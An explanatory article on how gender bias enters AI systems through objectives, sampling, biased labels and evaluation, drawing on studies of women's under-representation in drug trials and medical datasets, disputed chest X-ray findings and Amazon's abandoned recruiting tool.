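# How gender bias enters AI systems through historical data, design objectives and untested assumptions

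## How an AI system is built and what counts as gender bias

An AI system is gender-biased when it systematically treats, portrays or serves people differently by gender and their relevant circumstances do not justify the difference. Even if nobody intends it, diagnostic software may miss more ill women than ill men, and a hiring program may rank women below equally good men. Most such systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in recorded examples instead of following rules written by developers, and the resulting model applies those patterns to new cases. The usual explanation for the bias, that "the data are biased", is often true but too vague to help anyone repair a system.

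*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical cases. In the first, an engineer notices that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds pictures of women until her data has as many women as men, and the detector gets better on women. In the second, her co-worker wants a model that predicts which candidates will suit a job, and he has records of candidates whom people have rated. His model predicts that women will be suitable far less often than men. He also adds many more records of women, but the model's results don't change.

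The smile detector was trained on accurate answers, but too few of them were for women. People can tell whether a woman in a photograph is smiling, so each new picture added accurate information. The co-worker had plenty of answers, but they were biased. He wanted to predict ability but had only raters' opinions of it. If the raters took half a point off women for the same performance, ten thousand more records would repeat that deduction, and the model would learn it more exactly. Amazon had this problem with a recruiting tool that it later dropped.

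Random errors in the ratings would have done less damage than errors that run against one group, which do not cancel out. Suresh and Guttag point out that if measurement adds only random noise, a model with enough data reaches the same result as it would with correct measurements.

### From a problem to a working system

Following one system from the first decision to daily use helps show where such faults enter. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), which revises a framework published two years earlier, uses a loan-approval system as its example.

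The lender first has to choose an objective, the quantity that developers build the system to raise or lower. It might be the number of wrong predictions about repayment, or it might be profit. These goals differ because a customer who always pays late, with fees, can be a poor risk but still profitable. Fairness is seldom the objective. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, observes that developers typically optimise models for accurate prediction and efficient operation.

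To collect data, the lender next picks a population, such as everyone in the state or everyone who has applied for a loan before, and draws a sample from it. Repayment records exist only for people who got a loan, so earlier loan officers' choices have already shaped the sample.

For each person in the sample, the developers choose features and a label. Features are the facts given to the model, such as income, occupation and debt history. The label is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, here whether the person paid back an earlier loan. Many features and labels are proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for something else. A credit score, for example, is a proxy for creditworthiness. A feature can also be a proxy for gender. Women made up 3.1% of carpenters in the US in 2023, according to labour statistics tabulated in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and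 Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024). A person's occupation therefore reveals a good deal about their gender, even if the data doesn't include gender.

With 1,000 records, the developers might use 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for testing. During training, a computer adjusts the model step by step to shrink the gap between its predictions and the labels. The finished model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the lender sets a cut-off. In Baumann's notation, the decision for applicant *i* is yes if the score ŷᵢ exceeds the cut-off τ, and no otherwise.

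Developers test the model on the 300 records not used in training. They may also run it on benchmarks, which are shared datasets for comparing models. Once the system is in use, a loan officer reads the scores, and the applicants may differ from the people in the sample.

Systems that generate text or pictures go through additional training stages, which *The Gold in Bias* (2026) adds to the older list. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then shapes its behaviour using examples and ratings from people or automated systems. Those ratings are also labels, so a chatbot can have the same fault as the job-candidate model.

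### Where harm can enter

The 2019 paper listed six sources of harm across these stages, and the 2021 version added a seventh, learning bias. The lending examples in the table are illustrations, not findings.

| Stage | Source of harm | What it might look like in lending |
|---|---|---|
| The world before any data | Historical bias | Accurate records show that women earned less, because employers paid them less, and the model scores them lower |
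| Collecting data | Representation bias | The records contain few women who own businesses, so the model predicts poorly for them |
| Features and labels | Measurement bias | Couples' loans stand in the husband's name, so the wife's good payment record is missing |
| Training | Aggregation bias | One model gives a gap in employment the same meaning for a woman after maternity leave as for a man after a dismissal |
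| Training | Learning bias | Developers shrink the model to save computing power, and it loses most accuracy on the smaller group |
| Testing | Evaluation bias | The test records include few women, or one accuracy figure covers everybody |
| Use | Deployment bias | Staff take a score designed for approving loans and set interest rates with it, which nobody tested on women |

Historical bias remains even in accurate data, because the world they record was unequal. Representation bias arises when the data contain too few examples of a group for the model to work well on it, which can happen even when the sample is representative. In Suresh and Guttag's example, pregnant people make up perhaps 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, so even a perfect sample of those adults gives a model few examples of them to learn from.

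Even with equal numbers from two groups, a single model may not fit both, a problem called aggregation bias. The 2019 paper mentions HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels appear to differ in complex ways by ethnicity and gender, so a model that applies the same interpretation to everybody's levels may suit no group well.

The category of learning bias comes from newer research on training methods. Some methods stop a model from revealing details about individuals in its training data, partly by weakening the influence of rare cases. Compressing a model has a similar effect, because a model with limited capacity retains frequent patterns over rare ones.

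Suresh and Guttag also write the process as a chain of functions, which shows why the co-worker's remedy had to fail. X and Y are the true features and the true outcome, such as a candidate's real experience and real ability. A sampling function *s* determines which people enter the dataset. Two further functions, *r* and *t*, turn X and Y into the recorded values, X′ and Y′. Training yields a function *f* from X′ to Y′. Another function, *k*, computes the test results, and *h* turns a prediction and outside information into a decision. Adding more women to the dataset changes only *s*, where the smile detector's fault lay. The job-candidate model's fault lay in *t*, the step from ability to rating, and every new record went through the same *t*.

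The 2019 version places historical bias in *r* and *t*, and presents changes to the sample as unlikely to help much. The 2021 version places it in X and Y themselves, and presents deliberately over- or under-sampling some people as a possible way to offset it.

The categories overlap, as both versions acknowledge, and a real system can have several of these biases at once. The heart-attack detector that replaces the smile detector in the 2021 paper is arguably an example. More records of women improve it, but if doctors failed to recognise some women's heart attacks, the new records contain the same omissions. Other authors classify bias differently. *Bias by Design?* (2025) describes what one scheme calls institutional bias as a mixture of historical and aggregation bias. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had already sorted bias in computer systems by origin in 1996, and their "preexisting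 bias" covers some of what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) still builds on Suresh and Guttag's scheme and extends it to nine sources of bias.

A more serious gap is that Suresh and Guttag's sequence starts with data collection, after somebody has already decided what to predict and why. Learning bias does concern the objective, but only as a formula used in training. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) start earlier, with a "pre-design" stage in which people frame the problem and decide whether it needs AI at all. They add that it matters who holds power over those decisions. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*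 (2025) also puts purpose before population and data, and shows later steps leading back to earlier ones. Purpose needs its own scrutiny because a lender could collect balanced data, measure everything well and test thoroughly, and still build a system that finds the customers who pay the most in fees. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that need more representative data from those that need a change in what they predict.

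### Sex, gender and two kinds of harm

Sex refers to bodily traits such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy. Gender refers to social roles and expectations, and to how people identify and present themselves. A safe drug dose may depend on sex, while a recruiter who reacts to the name on a résumé is reacting to gender. Both can matter in a heart-attack case, since symptoms may vary with sex and a doctor's readiness to take them seriously may vary with the patient's gender.

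Research on AI often merges sex and gender. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021), a study of image search, states that "gender refers to biological sex", although a photograph shows only how a person looks. Suresh and Guttag wrote in 2019 that patients of different "genders" may present differently, and in 2021 changed the word to "sexes". Software that infers gender from faces is another example. Schwartz and colleagues report that it frequently classifies young boys as girls and, as women age, increasingly classifies them as men. Many datasets have a single field for sex or gender with two possible values, so much of the evidence compares women with men and does not cover anyone else.

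Suresh and Guttag also divide the harms into two kinds, following 2017 work by Solon Barocas and colleagues. A harm of allocation withholds something from people, such as a job or a loan. A harm of representation stigmatises or stereotypes them, as when a language model repeatedly makes the nurse a woman and the engineer a man. Harms of allocation get more attention, partly because they are easier to count. But stereotypes can influence people's beliefs about who does which job, and there is some evidence of this from image search.

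### The world as it is or as it ought to be

"Bias" has a statistical meaning and a moral one, and the same output can be biased in one sense but not the other. The international standards body ISO, which Schwartz and colleagues quote, defines bias as "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". By that definition, a model that reproduces an unequal world exactly has no bias. The same model can still have historical bias, which the 2019 paper defines as a mismatch between the world as it is and the values that people want a model to carry.

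In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States. Suresh and Guttag asked whether 5% of the pictures in an image search for "CEO" should therefore show women. They left the judgement to the people whom the results affect, and noted that Google had already raised the share of women in its results. The 2021 version of their paper omits the example.

Even if a search engine should show the world as it is, someone has to choose which population its results should match. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Two health insurers just overtook GM as the highest-ranked women-led companies*, counts 56 women leading Fortune 500 companies, or 11.2%. Among the 500 largest companies worldwide, Fortune (2026) counts 34, or 6.8%. In the 2023 labour statistics, women were 30.6% of all US chief executives, at firms of every size. Langston (2015), in *Who's a CEO?*, recounts that when researchers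 examined Google's results in July 2013, women made up 11% of the people in the pictures and 27% of US chief executives, so the researchers concluded that the results under-represented women. The same 11% would almost match the share of women leading Fortune 500 companies in 2026.

Other researchers measure bias against an even split between men and women. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used this baseline and found statistically significant departures in more than 110 of 120 cases; three of the four models drew CEOs mostly as men. A model that matched the 30.6% exactly would also fail this test given enough pictures, so a finding that a model "is biased" means little if the reader doesn't know the baseline.

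The case for departing from the statistics depends on how pictures affect viewers. In the experiment that Langston describes, volunteers estimated how many women worked in various jobs. Two weeks later, they saw manipulated image search results and estimated again. The pictures accounted for 7% of the second estimates on average. The effect was small, and the study did not test whether it lasted, though people run many searches.

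The philosopher Silk (2024), however, warns that correcting a model's output can distort our understanding of society, and argues that a society should also correct the practices behind the data. Correcting output can also introduce factual errors. According to Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, when Google's Gemini was asked in 2024 for an image of the Apollo 11 crew, it included a woman, although all three astronauts were men.

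Unlike that request, a search for "CEO" alone has no correct answer, because someone illustrating a careers leaflet and someone studying who runs large companies need different pictures. Google's adjustment also turned out to be narrow. A later University of Washington study found that results for "CEO" now matched the job statistics, but that adding "United States" to the search returned fewer women.

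The argument that a model merely reflects the world is weaker when the model is used to make decisions about individuals. A lender can reasonably consider a woman's own income, but it is harder to justify counting the average income of women against her, even if that average is accurate.

### Two basic measures

Harms of allocation can be measured by comparing selection rates, the share of each group that a system picks. If a hiring program invites 30 of 100 male applicants to interview and 18 of 100 female applicants, the rates are 30% and 18%, and the women's rate is 60% of the men's. US federal guidelines on employee selection, which Schwartz and colleagues cite, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Selection rates can be computed without knowing who deserved an interview, so a gap alone does not prove bias, because the applicants' qualifications might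 differ.

The false-negative rate is the share of true cases that a model misses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a disease, and a model detects 85 of the men and 70 of the women. It misses 15% of the ill men and 30% of the ill women, so an ill woman is twice as likely to go undetected. A single overall rate can hide this difference. At the same rates, if the patients were 900 ill men and 100 ill women, the model would miss 135 men and 30 women, or 16.5% of the total, which is close to the men's rate. Improving one measure can also worsen another.

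The false-negative rate also has a weakness, because testers usually know who was diagnosed but not who was ill. Suresh and Guttag cite evidence that doctors more often misdiagnose women, or fail to diagnose them, when self-reported pain is a symptom. The test records list a woman with an undiagnosed illness as healthy. If the model also misses her illness, the test counts that as correct, and the measured false-negative rate for women is too low.

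## Too few women in medical data

The best-known cases of representation bias come from medicine, partly because advice from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, kept most women out of the first tests of new drugs for sixteen years from 1977. Drugs normally go through three phases of trials before approval. Researchers look for a safe dose in a small number of people in phase 1, try the drug on patients in phase 2, and compare it with a placebo or an older treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients in phase 3. According to the National Academies' *Women's Participation in Clinical Research*, the 1977 guidelines advised that women of "childbearing potential" should take part only after early phase 2 trials and certain animal tests. The phrase covered almost every woman before the menopause, including those who used contraception.

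Regulators feared harm to a fetus, which thalidomide had caused on a large scale about fifteen years earlier. Researchers also worried about hormonal cycles and interactions with contraceptives (Zaaijer and Groen, 2026, *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*), and none of these problems arose with young men.

The 1977 guidelines covered only early trials and made an exception for women with life-threatening diseases. Advocates argued that they discouraged companies from including women in later trials too, as the FDA acknowledges in its own history. In 1992 government auditors reported on drugs approved between January 1988 and June 1991. According to the FDA's summary, they concluded that trials had too few women given how many of the patients were women. Companies often hadn't checked whether a drug worked differently in the two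 sexes, either. These findings fit the advocates' complaint but don't prove that the guidelines were the cause. The FDA had also done little to press companies to check for sex differences. When it first required them to analyse particular groups of patients, in 1985, its list covered children, older people and patients with kidney failure, but FDA records show that it left out sex.

In a new guideline in 1993, the FDA withdrew its restriction on women in early trials and said it expected companies to include both sexes and analyse their results by sex. NIH's *Food and Drug Administration Guideline for the Study and Evaluation* (1993) informed researchers of the change that August. David Kessler, who ran the FDA, wanted "a reasonable number of women" in trials so that researchers could compare the sexes, but said the agency wasn't asking for many extra studies, according to the Los Angeles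 Times' *FDA to Change Drug Research Policy on Women*.

Including women is of limited use if nobody analyzes their results separately. Zaaijer and Groen give the example of zolpidem, a sleeping pill. Women report insomnia about 1.5 times as often as men, yet the FDA took roughly two decades after approving the drug to lower the recommended dose for them. Researchers had to split the data by sex to see that women cleared the drug differently and were more impaired the next morning.

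### Who takes part in trials now

Few UK trials now exclude either sex, but nearly all still exclude pregnant and breastfeeding women. *Analysis of 4616 clinical trial initial submissions* (Manfrin, 2025) examined applications that the UK medicines regulator received between February 2019 and October 2023. About 90% of the trials were open to both sexes, 6.1% took only men and 3.7% took only women. Pregnant women could take part in 1.1% of the trials and breastfeeding women in 0.6%, according to the University of Liverpool's *Major UK clinical trials analysis finds new opportunities to drive medical breakthroughs* (2025).

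The tilt towards men is small but clearest in the early phases, where the 1977 policy applied. Of 1,051 phase 1 trials in Italy, 4% took only men and 1.6% only women, according to *Tracking a decade of phase I clinical trials in Italy*. In phase 3, women-only trials are more common than men-only trials. Of the 27,218 phase 3 trials in *Sex Distribution of Clinical Trial Participants*, registered from 2000 to the start of 2024, 9.4% took only women and 3.3% only men.

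These figures are counts of trials, and a trial open to everybody can still enroll mostly men. Zaaijer and Groen therefore counted participants in pivotal trials, the ones on which the FDA bases an approval, for drugs approved between 2015 and 2023. Women made up 54.5% of participants on average, or 50.8% excluding trials for diseases specific to one sex. So companies no longer test new drugs mostly on men, at least for drugs that reach the US market.

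Women can make up about half of trial participants on average and still be heavily over- or under-represented in particular trials, because many diseases don't affect women and men equally. Zaaijer and Groen compared women's share of each trial with their share of patients with the disease. They found no statistically significant difference in 43.5% of 191 trial groups, while women were over-represented in 23% and under-represented in 33.5%. The IQVIA Institute (2025), which belongs to a company that runs trials for drug makers, used a looser test on a wider set of trials from 2015 to 2024. It found women more than 5% below their share of patients in 43% of trials, and men in 33%.

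| Disease | Women among patients | Women among participants in pivotal trials | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 67% | 40% | IQVIA Institute |
| Plaque psoriasis | 54% | about 30% | Zaaijer and Groen |
| Complicated urinary tract infection | 76% | 50% | Zaaijer and Groen |
| Cardiovascular disease | 54% | 42% | IQVIA Institute |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 71% | 80% | Zaaijer and Groen |
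| Migraine | 68.5% | 84–89% | Zaaijer and Groen |

Worry about pregnancy may still keep women out of psoriasis trials. The most common form of the disease tends to start at 16 to 22 in women and at 30 to 39 in men, so many of the women who could join a trial are of childbearing age. Some psoriasis drugs harm a fetus. Zaaijer and Groen suspect that companies exclude these women or that the women decline to take part, but they can't distinguish between the two explanations with their data.

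The evidence on heart disease is the most extensive and the least encouraging. Bley, Mathez and colleagues (2025), in *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials*, collected 1,593 trials published between 2018 and 2024, with almost 1.9 million participants, of whom 38.5% were women. Women's share was 28.0% in trials of ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, 37.5% in heart failure, 45.3% in high blood pressure and 59.8% in pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Bley and colleagues also divided women's share of participants by their share of patients, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares match. The median ratio was 0.77 overall and 0.57 in ischaemic heart disease. The ratio barely changed over the seven years.

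More recent approvals look somewhat better. According to the FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025*, women were 45% of participants in the trials behind drugs approved in 2025 for heart, blood, kidney and hormonal diseases, and 55% in those for autoimmune, inflammatory and lung diseases. The second figure would be about 64% without one large trial in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that affects more men than women. Women were 18% of participants in that trial. Because a single trial can change a yearly figure this much, 2025 alone is poor evidence of a trend.

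Sources disagree about whether women are underrepresented in cancer trials. Zaaijer and Groen found that women's enrolment matched their share of patients in 10 of 12 trials. But *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* pooled 98 trials and found that women's enrolment was 0.83 of their expected share, and the IQVIA Institute found that women were under-enrolled in 39% of cancer trials and men in 25%. The larger samples are probably more reliable. Zaaijer and Groen excluded drugs for rare diseases, which removed many cancer drugs. They also counted a trial as matched if the difference wasn't statistically significant, which is more likely in a small trial.

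### What AI developers train on

Developers often train diagnostic models on hospital records and scans, and rarely on drug trial data. Women may be well represented in those records and scans because they generally see doctors more often than men do. Trials still affect the records indirectly, by shaping which doses, symptoms and test results doctors regard as normal.

Studies of medical AI often don't report how many women are in the training data. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (Otokiti, Shih and Williams, 2025) reviewed 390 studies of AI models meant to guide patient care and found that 31% didn't report the gender make-up of their training data. Among American studies, the figure was 23%. A hospital considering one of these models may therefore be unable to find out how many women it was trained on. Almost a third of the sample came from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and very little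 from Africa or the Middle East, so the figures may not hold everywhere.

Even researchers who report how many women and men are in their data may not act on those numbers. For *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) read 60 papers on heart disease models. Women were consistently the minority in the papers that gave patients' sex, and only 3 of the 60 mentioned any difference in how well the model worked for women and men.

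Data on conditions specific to women are also incomplete. In *Towards equitable AI for women's health*, Schor, Caolo and colleagues (2026) catalogued 84 data sources that researchers can obtain. They found 26 relevant to cancer, but a shortage of data on common gynaecological conditions, menstruation, maternal health and women in poorer countries. The data that are available are not always useful for women's health. The catalogue includes a widely used set of heart-failure records in which only 105 of the 299 patients are women, and Straw and colleagues had already found that models built on those records fail women more often.

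### Why small numbers matter

The first effect of having few women is greater uncertainty about how well a model works for them. Suppose researchers test a model on 400 ill men and 100 ill women, and it misses the illness in a fifth of each group. The standard error of a rate *p* measured on *n* people is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 2 percentage points for the men and 4 for the women. It is twice as large for the women because there are a quarter as many of them. The true miss rate then plausibly lies between 16% and 24% for men, and between 12% and 28% for women.

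The same thing happens in training. A model learning what level of a liver enzyme suggests disease in women will usually make a less accurate estimate from 100 women than from 400. The error can cause it to miss ill women or flag healthy ones as ill.

The second effect does have a direction. Training reduces a model's average error over all the patients in the data. With men and women among them, the average is

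R = p_m R_m + p_w R_w

where R_m and R_w are the errors for men and women, and p_m and p_w are their shares of the data. Suppose 80% of the patients are men, and a possible adjustment would cut the men's error by 1 point and raise the women's by 3. The average changes by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2 points. By the only measure used in training, the model has improved, so the adjustment stays. With equal numbers of men and women, the same adjustment would raise the average by 1 point and training would reject it. The tipping point is where women are 25% of the patients.

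This can happen without anyone intending it. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't change the result, so a million patients with an 80–20 split still give the same −0.2.

However, equal numbers of women and men in a dataset don't guarantee equal results. With balanced data, an adjustment that cuts men's error by 3 points and raises women's by 1 still lowers the average error by a point. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026) similarly argue in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* that training models that read heart traces for the best overall result can worsen results for smaller groups, even when the data are fairly balanced.

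The formula also assumes that helping one group hurts the other. A model flexible enough to apply different rules to women and men may avoid this conflict. Separate models would avoid it altogether, but the women's model would learn only from women's records, which would make the first effect worse.

### Experiments that changed the share of women

The most direct test of these effects came from Argentina. In *Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets Produces Biased Classifiers for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise 14 findings on chest X-rays. They used two public collections, ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 images, and CheXpert, with 224,316 (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*). From these they built training sets of equal size in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of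 the images. They trained three neural network designs on these sets and tested every model on women and men separately.

The study measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a finding a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Models did worst on whichever sex was missing from the training set. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training set, its average AUC was still significantly lower than with a balanced set.

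This is strong evidence because the researchers controlled the proportion of women and men in the data. Women being harder to X-ray can't explain the drop, since men suffered the same drop when they were the minority. But the largest effects came from proportions that real collections don't have. Women supply over 40% of the images in ChestX-ray14, so the experiment doesn't explain a large gap in a model trained on the whole collection.

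The evidence from blood tests is less clear. Straw and Wu (2022) rebuilt four common types of model for detecting liver disease using the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, a public set of records from 441 men and 142 women that many researchers had already used for this purpose. They trained each model 100 times on different random portions of the data and averaged the results. Overall accuracy ranged from 71% to 79%, in line with earlier papers, and differed by no more than about 3 points between the sexes. Some models were slightly more accurate for women.

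All four types had higher false-negative rates for women, meaning that they missed a larger share of ill women than of ill men. The gap ranged from about 3 to 24 percentage points. It was largest for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, at 24 points, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, at 21. Earlier papers had recommended both of these models. Healthy men got more false alarms than healthy women. These opposite errors nearly cancelled out in the accuracy figure, which is presumably why nobody had noticed them.

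Straw and Wu then balanced the sexes in the data. Accuracy rose for every type of model and was 6 to 11 points higher for women than for men. Yet the models still missed a larger share of ill women than of ill men. The gap was 10 to 23 points when the researchers also used software to pick the five most useful measurements.

Straw and Wu balanced the set with SMOTE, a method that makes artificial records by blending real ones, so their experiment didn't test whether data on more real women would help. If two women have enzyme readings of 40 and 60, SMOTE might add a record with a reading of 52. The artificial records count in the average error, so they address the second effect. But they add no new information about how liver disease looks in women, so the first effect remains. Straw and Wu also seem to have created these records before setting aside records for testing. If so, some test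 records were blends of records the model had trained on, and part of the gain in accuracy may not be real.

Straw and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2024 with the 299 heart-failure patients. This time the models predicted whether a patient would die during the study, so a false negative is a death the model failed to predict, although the paper calls these errors missed diagnoses. The researchers combined four training sets (the original mix, a balanced one, women only and men only) with four selections of measurements. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the models missed a significantly larger share of women's deaths than of men's, by 3 to 18 percentage points. The researchers concluded that none of the remedies they tried had solved the problem.

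The difference may arise because the measurements distinguish patients who died from survivors less well among women. It can't come from women dying less often, because 32% of both sexes died. Doctors judge heart failure partly by the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Men who died averaged 31% and male survivors 39%. Among women the figures were 38% and 42%, only about half as far apart. Age was also less informative for women, and balancing the data doesn't make either measurement more informative.

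Both studies are small, and their significance tests make the results look more certain than they are. Only 34 women in the heart-failure set died, so each test portion contained about ten of them, and one more missed death would raise the false-negative rate by about ten percentage points. Running the test 100 times reshuffles the same 34 women, so it can't show that other patients would have the same gap. The difference in ejection fraction could also be partly chance. The studies are better evidence that researchers had overlooked large gaps in popular datasets than of the size of such gaps in hospitals.

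### The dispute over chest X-rays

Larger studies of chest X-rays have found gaps between women and men even where women are hardly under-represented. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs in Under-Served Patient Populations*, trained models on several public collections, including MIMIC-CXR, a set of 377,110 images from a Boston hospital, about 48% of them from women. The researchers counted how often a model reported "no finding" for a patient whose record listed a disease. In MIMIC-CXR, this happened more often to women than to men, and more often to Black patients and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes.

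Neither of the two statistical effects can explain much when the numbers are this close to even. Researchers have proposed anatomy, faulty labels and peculiarities of each dataset as other explanations.

The anatomical explanation is that breast tissue lies over part of the lungs on an X-ray and may hide signs of disease. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Sex-Based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-Ray Diagnosis?* They cropped the breasts out of the images and retrained the models, but the gaps remained. They also varied the share of women in the training data, as Larrazabal and colleagues had, and found that imbalance was not the only cause. The relative results for women and men differed strongly between two datasets, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. Since women's anatomy is the same in both, they attributed the gaps to factors specific to each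 dataset. Cropping is an imprecise test because it also removes part of the lungs, but the difference between the datasets is hard to explain by anatomy alone.

Labels are one such factor. Software, rather than radiologists, labeled most of these images for AI training. As Matsuo and colleagues explain, software extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels by searching radiologists' reports for keywords, and later researchers found many of the labels noisy or uncertain. CheXpert's software adds an "uncertain" category, which helps, but it still depends on the report. As with the ratings of job candidates, such errors would produce a gap only if they were biased against women.

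Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) raised this problem in a reply to the 2021 study. The test labels came from the same process as the training labels, so a measured gap might come from the labels rather than the model. They added that groups in a hospital's records can differ in which diseases they have and how ill they are. A single cut-off for everybody can then produce different error rates even if the model reads each group's images equally well. Women may still be under-diagnosed, but researchers can't determine from the public collections how much of the gap the model causes.

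*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares radiologists with a newer kind of model, which learns from images paired with written reports instead of a fixed list of labels. The models under-diagnosed disadvantaged groups more than the radiologists did, especially Black women. The gaps were therefore not limited to older models. However, the models tested have since been overtaken too, and their successors may not have the same gaps.

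On balance, the dataset explanation has the most support, but it is also the vaguest, because "the dataset" includes which patients went to that hospital, which machines it used and how its radiologists wrote their reports. Nobody has yet shown which of these matters most for women.

### What more data on women would repair

New records from real women help with both statistical effects by making the model's estimates for women more certain and giving women's errors more weight in the average. Developers can also correct the weighting without new patients. In a dataset that is 80% men, they can count every woman's error four times. Reducing the uncertainty is harder, because halving it takes four times as many women. Researchers include pregnant women in about one trial in ninety, so there is often too little data on them to reweight.

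Adding more records can't correct a faulty label, as with the job-candidate model. Troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is a standard sign of a heart attack, but Straw and colleagues cite evidence that the usual troponin criteria miss one in five heart attacks in women.

The women added to a dataset may also be unrepresentative. Zaaijer and Groen suspect that heart trials enrol too few women mainly because doctors have learned to look for symptoms more typical of men, and so fail to diagnose women. If they are right, recruiting more diagnosed women would bring in those whose disease resembles men's. The dataset could be half women and still contain few of those whom doctors, and models trained on doctors' records, are most likely to miss.

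## Past human decisions used as the right answer

Many labels record what somebody decided about a person, which may differ from what was true. A hospital's records show whom doctors diagnosed, and a company's records show whom managers hired. Developers use these labels because organisations hold thousands of them, while nobody has a list of who was really ill or who would have done the job best. Suresh and Guttag mention a similar substitution, in which the pain medication a doctor prescribed stands in for how much pain the patient felt.

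The model learns any bias against women in these decisions, just as it does from ratings of job candidates. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) finds that this kind of error is most serious in labels that represent employability, because those labels reflect biased human ratings.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known example is a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants. The Reuters journalist Dastin (2018) first reported on it in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, after speaking to five unnamed people familiar with the project. Amazon began the work in 2014 and gave it to a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. One source said the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those applicants.

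Amazon's team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models rated candidates from one to five stars. They had learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men.

By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that nearly every applicant listed, such as programming languages, because these didn't help to tell applicants apart. Incidental wording therefore had more influence on the ratings. The models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

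Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but nobody could guarantee that the models wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and their results were close to random. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Gender bias was therefore only one of the tool's faults, and it may not have been what ended the project. Amazon kept a much smaller version for tasks such as removing duplicate profiles, and later formed a new team to try again with a focus on diversity.

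It's unclear whether the tool kept any woman from getting a job. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

Dastin also doesn't say which label the models learned to predict. Later papers tend to supply one. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) says the model learned from past hiring data that men were more likely to get the job. That is plausible, but it goes further than the Reuters report. A mostly male set of résumés doesn't by itself teach a model to prefer men. If 1,000 of 10,000 applicants were women and Amazon had hired 5% of each sex, the word "women's" would not have helped predict who got hired. The penalty makes sense if Amazon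 had hired women at a lower rate than men, or if the models gave higher scores to people who resembled earlier applicants.

### Forty men and twenty women

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, and 50 of each are qualified. Managers hire 40 of the qualified men, 20 of the qualified women and nobody else. A model that perfectly predicts the managers' decisions will select 80% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women.

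With ten times as many records, 400 of 500 qualified men and 200 of 500 qualified women would be labeled "hired", and the model would learn the same rates of 80% and 40%. Reweighting the women's records doesn't help either, because the share of qualified women with that label stays at 40%.

Testing the model on records the developers set aside doesn't reveal the problem, because the same managers labeled those records. The table compares this model with one that selects everyone who is qualified.

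| | Model that copies the managers | Model that selects all 100 qualified people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the label "hired" | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy against true qualification | 80% | 100% |
| Qualified men missed | 20% | 0% |
| Qualified women missed | 60% | 0% |

The developers can see only the first row, so they would choose the model that copies the managers and record a false-negative rate of zero for both sexes. Comparing selection rates would at least raise suspicion, since the model picks 40% of all the men and 20% of all the women. But the company could answer that the men were better qualified, and nothing in its records would prove otherwise.

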